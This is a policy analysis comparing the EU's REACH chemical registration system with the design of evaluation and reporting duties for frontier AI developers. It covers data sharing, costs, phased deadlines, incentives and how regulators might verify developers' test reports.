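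A dialogue can examine content in depth and is much faster than an ECHA decision, which usually takes until the following year. By then, a developer that releases a model every three months would have replaced the one under review several times. But a dialogue does not have to end in a public decision, so outsiders may not learn whether the office was satisfied or just stopped asking. ECHA's letters to registrants suggest that informal pressure works on many companies, but that a large group will do nothing until the regulator goes further.

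The AI Act does not require the office to check a minimum share of models. Such a minimum would make little sense, because only a few companies develop frontier models and the office could aim to examine all of their most capable ones, which would avoid ECHA's sampling problem. It is less clear whether the office has enough specialists. The European Commission said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff in total, but many of them work on research, innovation and general policy. ECHA used the equivalent of 59 people on dossier evaluation alone, and they worked with test methods that had been settled for years.

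#### Keeping model reports up to date

The EU's Code of Practice has a stricter rule on updates than REACH. A developer that has signed it must update its Model Report when it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for instance after a serious incident. If a deliberate change to the model requires an update to the report, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Under REACH, a company that learns of a new hazard has six months to update its dossier and can keep selling the chemical in the meantime.

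The Code also requires an updated report at least every six months for a developer's most capable models. The developer can skip the update if the model has not changed, if the developer will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed. This resembles the expiry date the Commission wanted for chemical registrations, except that it exempts developers with nothing new to report.

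These duties depend on the developer noticing and admitting that something has changed. The AI Office can see whether a six-monthly report has arrived. To find out whether a developer should have sent one earlier, it would have to compare the current model with the one described in the report, which its right of access allows. Developers that did not sign the Code must comply with the AI Act but are not bound by this timetable.

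#### State enforcement

California's SB 53 lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. Violations include failing to publish a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and breaking a commitment in the developer's own safety framework.

The attorney general can therefore act on the content of a report, but does not review each one as it comes out. The law also gives the state little basis for objecting to a weak test that the developer describes honestly. A company that publishes a vague framework and follows it may comply fully while producing poor evidence. Whistleblowers inside a company are probably the state's best source on whether it did what it promised.

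New York's RAISE Act likewise relies on the state's attorney general for enforcement, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which could build the expertise to read developers' documents closely. That would be hard for a prosecutor who handles only an occasional case.

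#### Access before release in the United States

The US federal government comes closest to checking content before a product reaches the market, through CAISI's agreements with five developers and the framework in the June 2026 executive order. The order provides for up to 30 days of early access. If a developer grants all 30 days, that is about as long as the EU Code's standard period for outside evaluations.

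Testers with access to the model can find things the developer missed or left out of its report, which nobody can do by reading a dossier. But the framework is voluntary and sets no minimum for evidence, so a developer could in principle withhold a model or limit the tests. CAISI's findings also do not determine whether a model can go on sale. To stop a release, the government would need to persuade the developer or use another law, as the Commerce Department did with export controls in June.

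## Sharing data and paying for it

When ECHA orders new data on a solvent, the companies that registered it normally pay for one study between them. They share most of their original data in the same way, under the principle of "one substance, one registration".

### How joint registration works

Companies that pre-registered the same phase-in substance automatically became members of a forum for exchanging data. One of them, the lead registrant, files the common hazard data for the group. The others still register individually, but they buy a "letter of access" that lets them rely on the lead's studies.

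ECHA's *Guidance on data sharing* (2022) explains how companies should divide the cost of shared data. The costs must be fair, transparent and the same for companies in the same position, and nobody may profit from sharing. A company pays only for the data it needs, so one in a low tonnage band does not have to help fund a study that only higher bands require. According to ECHA, groups most often value an old study at what it would cost to repeat today, but they can use the original cost if they can document it.

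Suppose ten companies need the same data, and their group has spent €300,000 on studies and €100,000 on administration. Each company's share is €40,000. If an eleventh company joins, the share falls to about €36,400, and the newcomer's payment lets the group refund about €3,600 to each of the others. If the first ten had worked separately, they would have spent €3 million on studies, and laboratories would have run every animal test ten times. According to the European Commission, registrants met the data requirements through sharing and avoided unnecessary animal tests in more than 97% of cases.

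### One dataset behind many registrations

If the lead registrant relies on a poor read-across argument, every company with a letter of access relies on it too. ECHA's compliance checks in 2025 covered about six registrations per substance, so one bad argument can easily affect half a dozen registrations. Correcting that argument can also fix all of them at once.

REACH offers some protection against a weak lead dossier. A company can opt out of part or all of the common data and submit its own if it disagrees with the lead's selection, would face disproportionate costs or would have to reveal confidential information. ECHA's *Report on the Operation of REACH and CLP 2016* (2016) counted 1,075 such cases, and in 72% of them the company disagreed with the lead's data. The lead may have chosen badly, or the other company may have preferred a more flattering study. Either way, the regulator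 gets additional data on the same chemical. ECHA's *Board of Appeal decision on a joint submission dispute* held that a lead cannot exclude a company that relies entirely on its own data.

Opting out is rare, though, and most members have little reason to examine data that someone else has already filed. The Food Packaging Forum's *ECHA publishes five-year REACH and CLP review* notes that they also have little incentive to help pay for updates. In the Commission's public consultation, 41 respondents, mostly companies, complained that the system encourages free-riding, especially on updates.

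A well-run group can do work that few of its members could afford alone. Lyons-Darden's *A decade of REACH* describes the nickel industry's consortia, which manage joint dossiers for 13 substances. The consortia have updated most of these dossiers every year since 2010 and screened more than 30,000 published papers. This is the industry's own account, and the consortia are unusual in updating so often.

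### Disputes and registrations outside the system

A company that cannot agree on terms with the existing registrants can ask ECHA to decide whether both sides made every effort to reach an agreement. By January 2017, ECHA had received 61 of these disputes. They clustered around the deadlines, with 13 over phase-in substances in 2010 and 16 in 2013, but no more than four in any other year up to 2015.

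The number of disputes is small compared with the number of joint registrations, but ECHA doubted that this proved good cooperation. Some disputes involved groups of more than 70 companies, and under many agreements, disagreements went to an arbitrator first. ECHA's helpdesk also received almost 1,000 questions about managing the forums before the 2013 deadline. A third of the disputes up to 2015 ended without a decision, mostly because the parties settled. ECHA decided about half of the rest in favour of the company seeking access.

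National authorities most often heard complaints about high or unexpected prices, poor communication, lack of transparency, and risks to confidentiality and intellectual property. In a dispute over textile dyes, negotiations lasted more than five years, from November 2012 to March 2018, two months before the last registration deadline, according to Fieldfisher, the law firm that represented the winning side. ECHA then refused the companies permission to use the animal studies, but its Board of Appeal annulled the refusal in December 2020. ECHA was still deciding data-sharing disputes in January 2024.

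Other companies avoided the negotiations. In 2016 about 700 registrations were outside the joint system in breach of the rules, roughly two-thirds of them for intermediates. Some also contained poor data. The companies that stayed outside saved the cost of gathering data and running a group, which gave them a short-term advantage over competitors that had paid.

In January 2016, ECHA changed its software to reject separate registrations for substances that already had a joint one. It also wrote to 157 of the companies outside the joint registrations, giving them six months to join or file a dispute before it revoked their registration numbers. ECHA can therefore bar a company from the market for refusing to join a joint registration, although it says it cannot do so when a company ignores a final order for missing data.

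Finding a company to lead has also become harder. The forums stopped operating in June 2018, but the duties to share data and answer ECHA's orders continue. The European Commission reported ECHA's view that most of the responsibility would fall on the lead registrant and that fewer companies were willing to take it on.

### Predicted and actual costs

The European Commission forecast the cost of registration before REACH became law. Later surveys asked companies what they had spent.

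| | 2010 deadline | 2013 deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | About €1.15 billion in total | €193,367 per substance |
| Estimate afterwards | €2.1 billion in total | €153,195 per substance |
| Difference | About 83% higher | About 21% lower |

Part of the cost overrun in 2010 came from payments between companies for access to existing studies, which the forecast had left out. These payments are a cost to the buyer but income to the seller. After adjusting for such transfers, the European Commission estimated the combined cost of the first two deadlines at around €2.3 billion, compared with about €2.6 billion before the adjustment.

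Sharing data also created costs. The Commission had proposed voluntary joint registration, so its forecast did not include the full expense of running compulsory groups. In the disputes that reached ECHA, administration made up about 30% of the total cost in 2010 and over 40% in 2013. These figures suggest that spending on lawyers, consultants and meetings can offset a good part of what companies save by not repeating tests, although groups that end up in disputes may have unusually high overheads.

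Companies also used computer predictions less than the forecast had assumed, which raised costs, although greater use of read-across partly made up for it.

The surveys are too weak to show how far the forecasts were wrong. The original forecast falls just inside the 2010 estimate's range of €1.1 billion to €4.1 billion. The 2013 figure, a total of €459 million for 2,998 substances, comes from the European Commission's *Monitoring the Impacts of REACH on Innovation, Competitiveness and SMEs* (2015). Only 86 of the 566 companies that answered its online survey supplied usable cost data. Officials had also built the forecast from laboratories' price lists and an analysis of missing data, while the later studies relied on companies' own accounts, and companies that wanted lighter rules had a reason to report high costs.

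For the 2018 deadline, the same study expected registration to cost €228 million for substances at 1 to 10 tonnes, less than the €295 million originally forecast. For those at 10 to 100 tonnes, it expected up to €1,136 million, nearly double the forecast of €581 million. The €1,136 million figure is a worst case in which regulators do not accept predictions and read-across as early as the forecast had assumed.

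### The burden on small firms

Registrants for the 2013 deadline paid about €66,000 on average, but most paid less because a few expensive registrations raised the average. The same bill is harder on a small firm because it sells less of the chemical and often has to hire a consultant for work that a large company's own staff can do. Newcomers typically had to pay for a letter of access all at once. A case study for the European Commission found that some of the 2010 cost-sharing rules were unfair and discriminatory.

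ECHA's registration fees were only 14% of costs in the 2013 round, but they could be half or more for simple dossiers from small firms. The EU cut fees for small firms that year, which ECHA says saved them €650,000, very little compared with the €459 million cost of the 2013 deadline. The discount was also hard to administer. When ECHA checked 1,770 claims about company size, 58% were wrong, often because the company had overlooked its ties to a larger owner.

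Lawmakers who exempt or subsidise small firms should therefore consider the price of the data and the cost of negotiating for it, as well as the regulator's fee. The first two matter far more to most small firms.

### What companies gained and lost by waiting

Companies in the first round had to build the system while using it. *Five years REACH* (2013), which gives the German chemical industry's view, describes how industry associations drafted model contracts from scratch while ECHA's software and guidance were still changing. Registrants in the second round benefited from this work, though they still found it hard to share costs with competitors.

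A company that waited could also pay to share a finished dossier if someone had already registered the same substance, but it could not wait until the data became free. REACH lets later registrants use a study summary without payment 12 years after it was submitted, so summaries filed for the 2010 deadline became free only in 2022, four years after the last deadline. A company that starts selling an old chemical today may pay nothing for those summaries.

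Waiting also had disadvantages. A latecomer had to negotiate with companies that were already on the market and lost little by replying slowly. If nobody had registered its substance, it had no dossier to buy into, and the low-volume chemicals due for registration in 2018 generally had less existing data. Small firms that decided late also could not spread the cost over several years.

British companies face a version of the same problem after losing access to EU dossiers. *The REACH (Amendment) (No. 2) Regulations 2026* (Martin, 2026), a notice to the Scottish Parliament, puts the cost of complying with the present UK requirements at an estimated £2 billion and attributes it to complex data-sharing agreements.

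### What AI developers could share

Ten companies that sell the same solvent can share one toxicity study. Each frontier model is unique to one developer, so a result for one model cannot replace a test of another. But developers can share the test itself, including the questions, scoring software and instructions for drawing out a model's abilities.

Sharing the design of a test saves less than sharing its results. Suppose a test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack costs $2 million to design and $100,000 to run. Five developers working alone would spend $2.1 million each. If they designed the test together, each would pay $400,000 for the design and $100,000 to run it, or $500,000. Under REACH, they would split the cost of running it too.

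Few cost figures for AI evaluations have been published, and they mostly cover running costs. In 2025 the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project led by researchers at Princeton University, spent about $40,000 testing nine models on nine existing benchmarks, or just under $2 for each of about 21,700 attempts. That total did not include the cost of creating the benchmarks. A laboratory trial with human novices would be far more expensive.

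#### Existing cooperation

Developers already share public benchmarks such as Cybench, but to get comparable scores they would also need to share a procedure for running the benchmarks.

In mid-2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Each company got a second opinion from a competitor with the skill to find problems, but the two did not have to agree on a common test. Government AI safety institutes from several countries have also run joint exercises to compare their methods.

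CAISI and Britain's AISI offer another way to share. Each tests models from more than one developer, so it can reuse a confidential test without showing one company's model to another. Taxpayers bear some of the cost, so there is also no need to find a company willing to lead.

#### Models that many firms build on

The closest AI equivalent to a joint registration would involve companies that adapt the same base model. If 200 companies fine-tune one downloadable model, they could all rely on the original developer's biological weapons evaluation and test only what they had changed. Most of them would fall below the EU's compute threshold for becoming a provider, so they would probably do this for their customers or to comply with another law.

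The argument fails if the adaptation adds biological data or removes the model's safeguards. A company would need to run at least a few quick tests before and after the change, much as the EU's Code of Practice requires for "similarly safe" models. Flaws in a careless original evaluation would also carry over to all 200 products, as flaws in a weak lead dossier do under REACH. To detect them, the companies would need to see how the developer ran its tests, but only the AI Office receives the full Model Report.

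#### Dangerous content and competition law

Some tests are unsafe to publish. Detailed questions about making a pathogen more infectious could help someone do it. Developers may also accidentally train on published questions, which would raise their models' scores without making the models more capable. A trusted evaluator can keep such a test private and run it for every developer, but outsiders then cannot check the questions.

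Competition law restricts what rivals may tell one another. ECHA advises chemical companies to exchange technical data on hazards but not production capacity, sales volumes or market shares. AI developers could follow a similar rule by sharing test procedures but not prices or release dates. Test results are harder to separate from business secrets, because a model's score on a hacking test also suggests to rivals how well it writes software. Developers that agreed among themselves to hold back any model that failed a common test might also be accused of restricting supply. They would run less risk if a regulator set the test and each developer reported separately to the regulator.

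## How phasing would affect evidence about AI models

A regulator that sets a common test for AI developers also has to decide when each of them must file the results. The case for giving some developers longer than others rests on four claims:

- Firms with more time run better tests.
- Early filers teach later ones.
- The regulator can review each group's evidence before the next group files.
- The riskiest products go first.

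REACH relied on all four claims, with mixed results. AI developers differ from chemical companies in ways that weaken some of them and strengthen others.

### More time for better tests

Chemical dossiers with the later deadline did better in the German audits, but the audits could not show that extra time was the reason. The baseline study also casts doubt on that explanation. According to the European Commission, the study's five-year update found better data on high-volume chemicals, and the ten-year update, which also covered medium-volume chemicals, found a similar improvement. If the extra two and a half years had made a large difference, including the medium-volume chemicals would probably have made the improvement larger, though the study was not designed to test this.

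Small firms had few staff to use the time that phasing gave them. In ECHA's *Survey of 2013 SME registrants* (2014), 39% of the small first-time registrants that replied had less than one half-time position for work on EU chemicals law. Such firms could use the extra time to spread out the work, but ECHA later found that many small firms had barely begun two years before the 2018 deadline.

Most AI tests don't require a long phase-in period. Evaluators can usually run them in days or weeks, and the EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as enough for most risks. Trials with human novices are an exception because they take much longer. Extra time also helps when a test method doesn't exist yet, but only if someone else is writing it, as standards bodies are doing for the EU's postponed high-risk rules.

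### Learning from early filers

Later chemical registrants could learn from earlier ones partly because ECHA published the earlier registrants' mistakes. ECHA's *Evaluation under REACH Progress Report 2013* (2014) marks in yellow the advice that also applied to firms in the 1-to-10-tonne band, more than four years before those firms' deadline. For example, the marked advice includes a warning that a toxicity figure from an unspecified computer model would not be acceptable.

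Consultants probably passed on experience too. Of the 16 lead registrants in ECHA's survey, 11 had hired a consultant to do the main work on the dossier, and in every case the consultant supplied the hazard data and the chemical safety report. The consultants may therefore have retained more of the lessons than the firms did. Many later filers were also newcomers. Small and medium-sized firms submitted 14% of dossiers for the 2010 deadline and 20% for the 2013 one.

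Developers of frontier models are better placed to learn because the same few companies file again with each new model and can draw on their own last report, without anyone having to wait. Smaller developers in a later group would need to see what the first group did, but under the Code only the AI Office receives the full Model Reports. The AI Office could publish common errors without naming companies, as ECHA did. Some lessons would soon be out of date, since advice on running a hacking test is of little use once the newest models pass nearly all of it.

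### Reviewing each group before the next

ECHA reviewed too few dossiers from the first deadline in time to help companies preparing for the second. By the end of 2013, seven months after the second deadline, it had checked 1,130 of the 19,772 dossiers from the first, or 5.7%. Because companies share data, those checks covered at least part of the data on about a third of the substances. But 61% of the checks that ECHA concluded in 2013 led to a draft decision asking for more information, and only a fifth of those drafts had become final by the end of the year. A company preparing a dossier for May 2013 therefore had few final decisions to learn from. The five-year gap before the last deadline gave ECHA a better chance to finish reviews that the remaining companies could use.

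The UK may repeat the problem. Defra plans compliance checks one, two and five years after the new submission deadlines, which are only one year apart. HSE could therefore finish its first round of checks on the day the second group has to file.

This claim is more plausible for AI because there are few models. In May 2026, CSIS identified about 18 models above the EU's higher compute threshold. Even if the true number is several times larger, a well-staffed office could read every report within a year. But a regulator that can read all the reports at once has little need to divide developers into groups.

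### Putting the riskiest products first

REACH first required registration of the highest-volume chemicals and those with known hazards, so its first phase left out lower-volume chemicals whose hazards nobody had tested for. An AI law that started with the models trained on the most compute would at first cover most of the most capable models but miss specialised ones.

A phased schedule for AI would also face a problem that chemical regulators do not. Small AI models gain abilities that only the largest ones used to have, whereas a solvent in a low tonnage band does not become more toxic while its maker waits for a deadline. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a future in which models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, and they admit they have no very good answer for how to regulate it. In that future, a compute band with a late deadline would contain models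 as dangerous as those that first worried legislators.

The EU has sometimes chosen the order in which it phases in AI rules by how clear the harm is. The July 2026 amendments that postponed the rules for recruitment and credit software also banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The law firm Cooley notes that the ban applied from 2 December 2026, with no exemption for systems already on the market. Legislators could recognise that harm without a technical standard, but they need test results for most catastrophic risks, so they cannot know the right order in advance.

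### The case against phasing

Delaying a duty leaves products in use without the required evidence. The dossiers companies completed for the last REACH deadline covered 10,708 substances, according to ECHA. That is about half of all substances registered under REACH, though larger producers may have registered some of the 10,708 earlier. Companies could sell these chemicals for eleven years under REACH before they had to file.

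Supporters of phasing can argue that a delay rarely leaves people with no information. British employers still have to provide safety data sheets, and the largest US AI developers already publish system cards. This argument is weakest for developers that publish no assessment of dangerous capabilities, because a later deadline would let them keep publishing none.

Fixed deadlines also encourage placeholder filings, whether they are phased or the same for everyone. A firm that runs out of time can submit a poor excuse for a missing test and hope that nobody reads it. Some of the waivers that Oertel and colleagues examined had no clear legal basis. A single deadline may make the problem worse if every developer needs the same few outside evaluators in the same month. Under either schedule, the remedy is to check the content of the filings.

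Critics also warn that one extension leads to another. The UK has postponed its chemical registration deadlines three times, and the dates for compliance checks are moving with them. Of the 210 respondents to Defra's consultation, 197 supported moving the checks, since HSE cannot check data it has not received. A few objected that this would delay scrutiny further. Each postponement also penalises firms that prepared on time and paid for data early.

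Repeated extensions are avoidable, though. The EU kept all three REACH deadlines, and it did not move the dates for general-purpose AI models when it postponed other parts of the AI Act. The British and EU postponements both happened because the detailed rules were not ready. A law could avoid this by counting the deadline from the date the regulator publishes the test, with basic duties applying in the meantime.

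For AI, the most important objection to phasing is that the evidence can go out of date before the deadline arrives. A simple calculation shows how much this depends on the product's lifespan.

### A worked comparison

This example is hypothetical, and only its failure rates come from the German audits. Developers must submit 60 test entries, each reporting one test of one model. The regulator can require all 60 today, or 20 today, 20 in one year and 20 in two years.

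Suppose 33% of entries in the first group are deficient, as in the top REACH tonnage band, and 24% of entries in later groups are, as in the next band down. If all 60 entries are due today, the 33% rate applies to all of them.

One date: 60 × 0.33 = 19.8 deficient entries

Three dates: (20 × 0.33) + (40 × 0.24) = 16.2 deficient entries

Extra waiting: (20 × 1) + (20 × 2) = 60 entry-years without evidence

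Phasing avoids 3.6 deficient entries, at a cost of almost 17 entry-years of waiting for each one.

That is an upper bound on the benefit of learning, because it assumes that learning explains the whole difference between the two REACH bands. Lighter data requirements, changes in the audit method and a different mix of substances explain some of it. If learning explained a third of the difference, the later groups would have a failure rate of 30%. Phasing would then avoid 1.2 deficient entries and lose 50 entry-years for each one avoided.

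The calculation leaves out the possibility that phasing would prevent a rush for evaluators. If a single deadline caused such a rush, more than 33% of the entries might be deficient.

#### Products that stay on sale for decades

Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how long people use the product afterwards. One measure is the number of years a product is on sale with a sound entry, assuming nobody corrects deficient entries.

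With one date, 40.2 entries are sound from the start. With three dates, 13.4 are sound from the start, another 15.2 arrive after one year and 15.2 more after two. If every product stays on sale for T years, where T is at least two, the totals are:

One date: 40.2 × T

Three dates: (43.8 × T) − 45.6

The totals are equal when T is about 12.7 years. Phasing does better for products that last longer, as many chemicals do. If learning accounts for only a third of the difference between the bands, the break-even point rises to 35 years.

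#### Models that last one year

Suppose instead that each model is on sale for one year. With one date, there are 40.2 sound entries during that year. With three dates, there are 13.4, because the other 40 entries fall due when their models are leaving the market or have left it. Three dates still produce fewer deficient entries (16.2), but this now matters little because most of the entries describe models that people have stopped using.

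The result also depends on what happens to each model's replacement. Suppose a new model takes the place of each old one every year and inherits its predecessor's deadline. Suppose too that failure rates fall to 24% after the first year under either calendar, because developers learn from the first round of reports. Over three years, the totals would be:

| | Entries filed | Sound entries |
|---|---|---|
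| One date | 180 | 131.4 |
| Three dates | 120 | 89.4 |

The 60 entry-years of delay now mean 60 entries that developers never file. Phasing also no longer has a learning advantage, because developers under a single date get the same practice by filing every year.

The EU AI Act avoids most of this loss because its duties apply to new models from release, and only older models get extra time. The example therefore argues more strongly against letting whole classes of developers start late than against the EU's treatment of older models.

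### Four designs and their incentives

Legislators have options besides setting one date or three dates. The table compares four designs on the four properties of good evidence. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has measured the effects of any of these designs on AI developers.

| Design | Complete | Compliant | Valid | Current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One date for all | High, if someone checks | Uneven at first, better with repeated filing | At risk if evaluators are scarce | Good, if new models need a report at release |
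| Compute bands with different dates | Low in the later bands until their dates | Later bands can use published guidance | Better only if test methods improve meanwhile | Poor for models with short lives |
| Duties triggered by capability | Low where nobody has tested | Hard to judge without a standard trigger test | At risk, because a weak test avoids the duty | Good, if developers test often |
| Basic duties now, deferral for named tests | High, with every gap listed | Good, if the regulator approves each plan | Good for slow tests, once results arrive | Good, if deferrals are short |

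#### One date for all

If evaluation duties begin on a single date, a developer's incentives just before it depend on how the law treats existing models. If existing models get extra time, a developer with an almost finished model has a reason to release it a week early, perhaps before its own testers are ready. If they get no extra time, the developer will be tempted to file whatever results it has. The second problem is easier to correct because the regulator has a report to question.

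#### Compute bands with different dates

A developer just below a compute threshold has a reason to stay there. Chemical companies had the same incentive under REACH. A study by the consultancy RPA, reported by Milmo (2017), identified three groups of vulnerable firms that might make up as much as 40% of small and medium-sized companies in the sector. One option for all three groups was to cut their output of individual chemicals to below one tonne a year. In the UK, some businesses told Defra that the transitional rules can force them to limit imports of a chemical to 999 kilograms a year.

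Companies just above a tonnage threshold may try to move below it. In *Tonnage band changes may now be taken into account during dossier evaluation process* (2022), ECHA announced that a company that had received a draft order for more data could still switch to a lower band until the order became final. The company has to prove how much it made or imported in the preceding calendar year. In November 2022, ECHA told one company that it had disregarded the company's switch because the company's own figures put it in the 100-to-1,000-tonne band for that year.

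A chemical company can sell less solvent next year, but an AI developer cannot reduce the computation it has already used to train a model. The incentive instead affects how developers plan and count their training runs. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect regulators to respond by auditing those runs, which would take up both sides' time without making any model safer.

Phased deadlines would give developers an incentive to stay below the threshold for early reporting, but this would save them the cost of an early report only until the next deadline. Developers would probably try harder to stay below a threshold that decides whether they are covered at all, because a permanent exemption is worth more.

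#### Duties triggered by capability

If extra duties begin when a model reaches a certain level of ability, a developer whose model is just below that level has a reason to use an easy test or stop after an ambiguous result. This defeats the purpose of the law if, as Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, its main aim for now is to help the public and policymakers understand the risks before they become obvious.

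One advantage of the design is that a new duty can begin on the day a model becomes dangerous, without legislators having to guess the date years earlier. To keep that advantage, a law would also need compulsory screening tests.

#### Basic duties now, deferral for named tests

In the last design, every developer reports on a short list of standard tests when it releases a model. It can postpone only tests named in the law, such as a trial with human novices, and only if it files a plan with an end date.

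REACH testing proposals are the precedent. ECHA ruled on 111 of them in 2013. It accepted the proposed tests in 71 cases, changed at least one test in 37 and rejected the test in three. In about a third of cases, the regulator changed, and perhaps improved, the plan before the company spent money on it. Companies also mostly kept their promises. When ECHA followed up 82 earlier decisions on testing proposals that year, it was satisfied with the results in 72.

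The weakness was that ECHA had too long to decide whether companies could run the tests they proposed. Companies included 770 testing proposals in 376 of their dossiers for the 2013 deadline, and REACH gave ECHA until June 2016 to evaluate those for the more demanding tests. Most AI models would be out of use before a three-year wait for permission ended.

Just before the date, a developer would want to defer the test most likely to produce bad news. It could then replace the model before the result was due and never run the test. A law could prevent this by transferring the unfinished test to the model's successor, or by requiring the developer to treat the model as dangerous until the result arrives. Anthropic and Meta have already added safeguards voluntarily after inconclusive biological tests. Under the second rule, a developer that expected a reassuring result would want to finish the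 test quickly.

### Proposals for tiered AI duties

Several bills have set more than one tier, but mostly to decide which models to cover. According to CSIS, California's vetoed SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and at least $100 million of computing to train, as well as fine-tuned models above 10^25 FLOP and $10 million. New York dropped a lower tier for distilled models from its RAISE Act, and SB 53, which California later passed, has no lower compute tier.

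A draft of SB 53 offered another way to cover smaller developers. The attorney general would have had to send the legislature a proposal after finding that these developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, and legislators would have decided whether to extend the law to them. CSIS calls this slower than the European Commission's power to designate a model directly, but more democratic. CSIS suggests that Michigan could adopt a similar provision in place of the $5 million threshold in its bill.

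None of these tiers gives smaller developers a later date. A legislator copying the REACH calendar would have to add one, but the worked example suggests that this would be a mistake for short-lived models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers instead of individual models, and their approach to timing differs accordingly. A covered company would report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its models, and on the tests and precautions it had used. Between reports, it would have to disclose any major decision likely to add substantial capability or risk, whether or not it called the result a new model.

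Requiring a report before each major decision has two advantages over a staggered deadline. The report covers whatever the company is training, storing or using at the time, so it cannot be limited to products that no longer exist. The law also need not define a "new" model, which is difficult when developers constantly retrain and combine existing ones. But developers would have a reason to call a major decision minor, and a regulator would need access to the company's systems to check.

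A spending test would miss small companies, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that large developers could escape it by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Banking and labour law already have tests for when to treat related companies as one, and there are so few firms at the frontier that evasion would be easy to notice.

### Paperwork and safety

Some critics would reject all of these designs because they think any compulsory filing rewards companies for producing documents instead of making products safer. REACH provides good evidence for this view. By the end of 2013, ECHA had checked 175 randomly chosen dossiers and had to ask for more information on 122 of them (70%), even though all had already passed the completeness check. A third of the small firms in ECHA's survey had no procedure for updating a dossier after filing it, which suggests that many considered their work finished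 once they had registered.

Filing duties can also remove products without making the remaining ones safer. Before the 2018 deadline, ECHA worried that companies' "portfolio rationalisation" (dropping chemicals to avoid the cost of registering them) "might be going quite far". An AI developer might likewise withdraw an old model that its customers rely on. That could be good if the model was dangerous, but the developer would be deciding based on cost. Withdrawing a downloadable model would not remove the copies people already have.

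When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", according to CSIS. A long report on a model could have the same effect if readers took its length as a sign of careful testing.

One reply is that nobody could have found or corrected the faults in chemical dossiers if companies had not had to file them. In 2013, ECHA followed up 80 letters in which it had pointed out weaknesses without issuing a formal order. Companies had fully or partly fixed the problem in 57 cases, ignored it in 17, and stopped making the chemical in the other six. The REACH baseline study also found better data on the same chemicals ten years later, though it could not prove that the law was the cause.

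A second reply is that companies work towards whatever the regulator checks. If it checks only that a report has arrived, it will get reports. AI regulators can do better at low cost, because they can rerun many of a developer's tests on the model itself. Suppose a developer reports 20 tests and has misreported five of them. If the regulator picks three at random and repeats them, the chance that it picks at least one of the five is:

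1 − C(15,3) / C(20,3) = 1 − 455/1,140 ≈ 60%

A chemical regulator would have to pay for three new laboratory studies to rerun three tests. Rerunning a test on an AI model would reveal only whether the developer had reported it wrongly. The regulator would still need experts to read the report for badly designed tests and for risks that the developer had left out.
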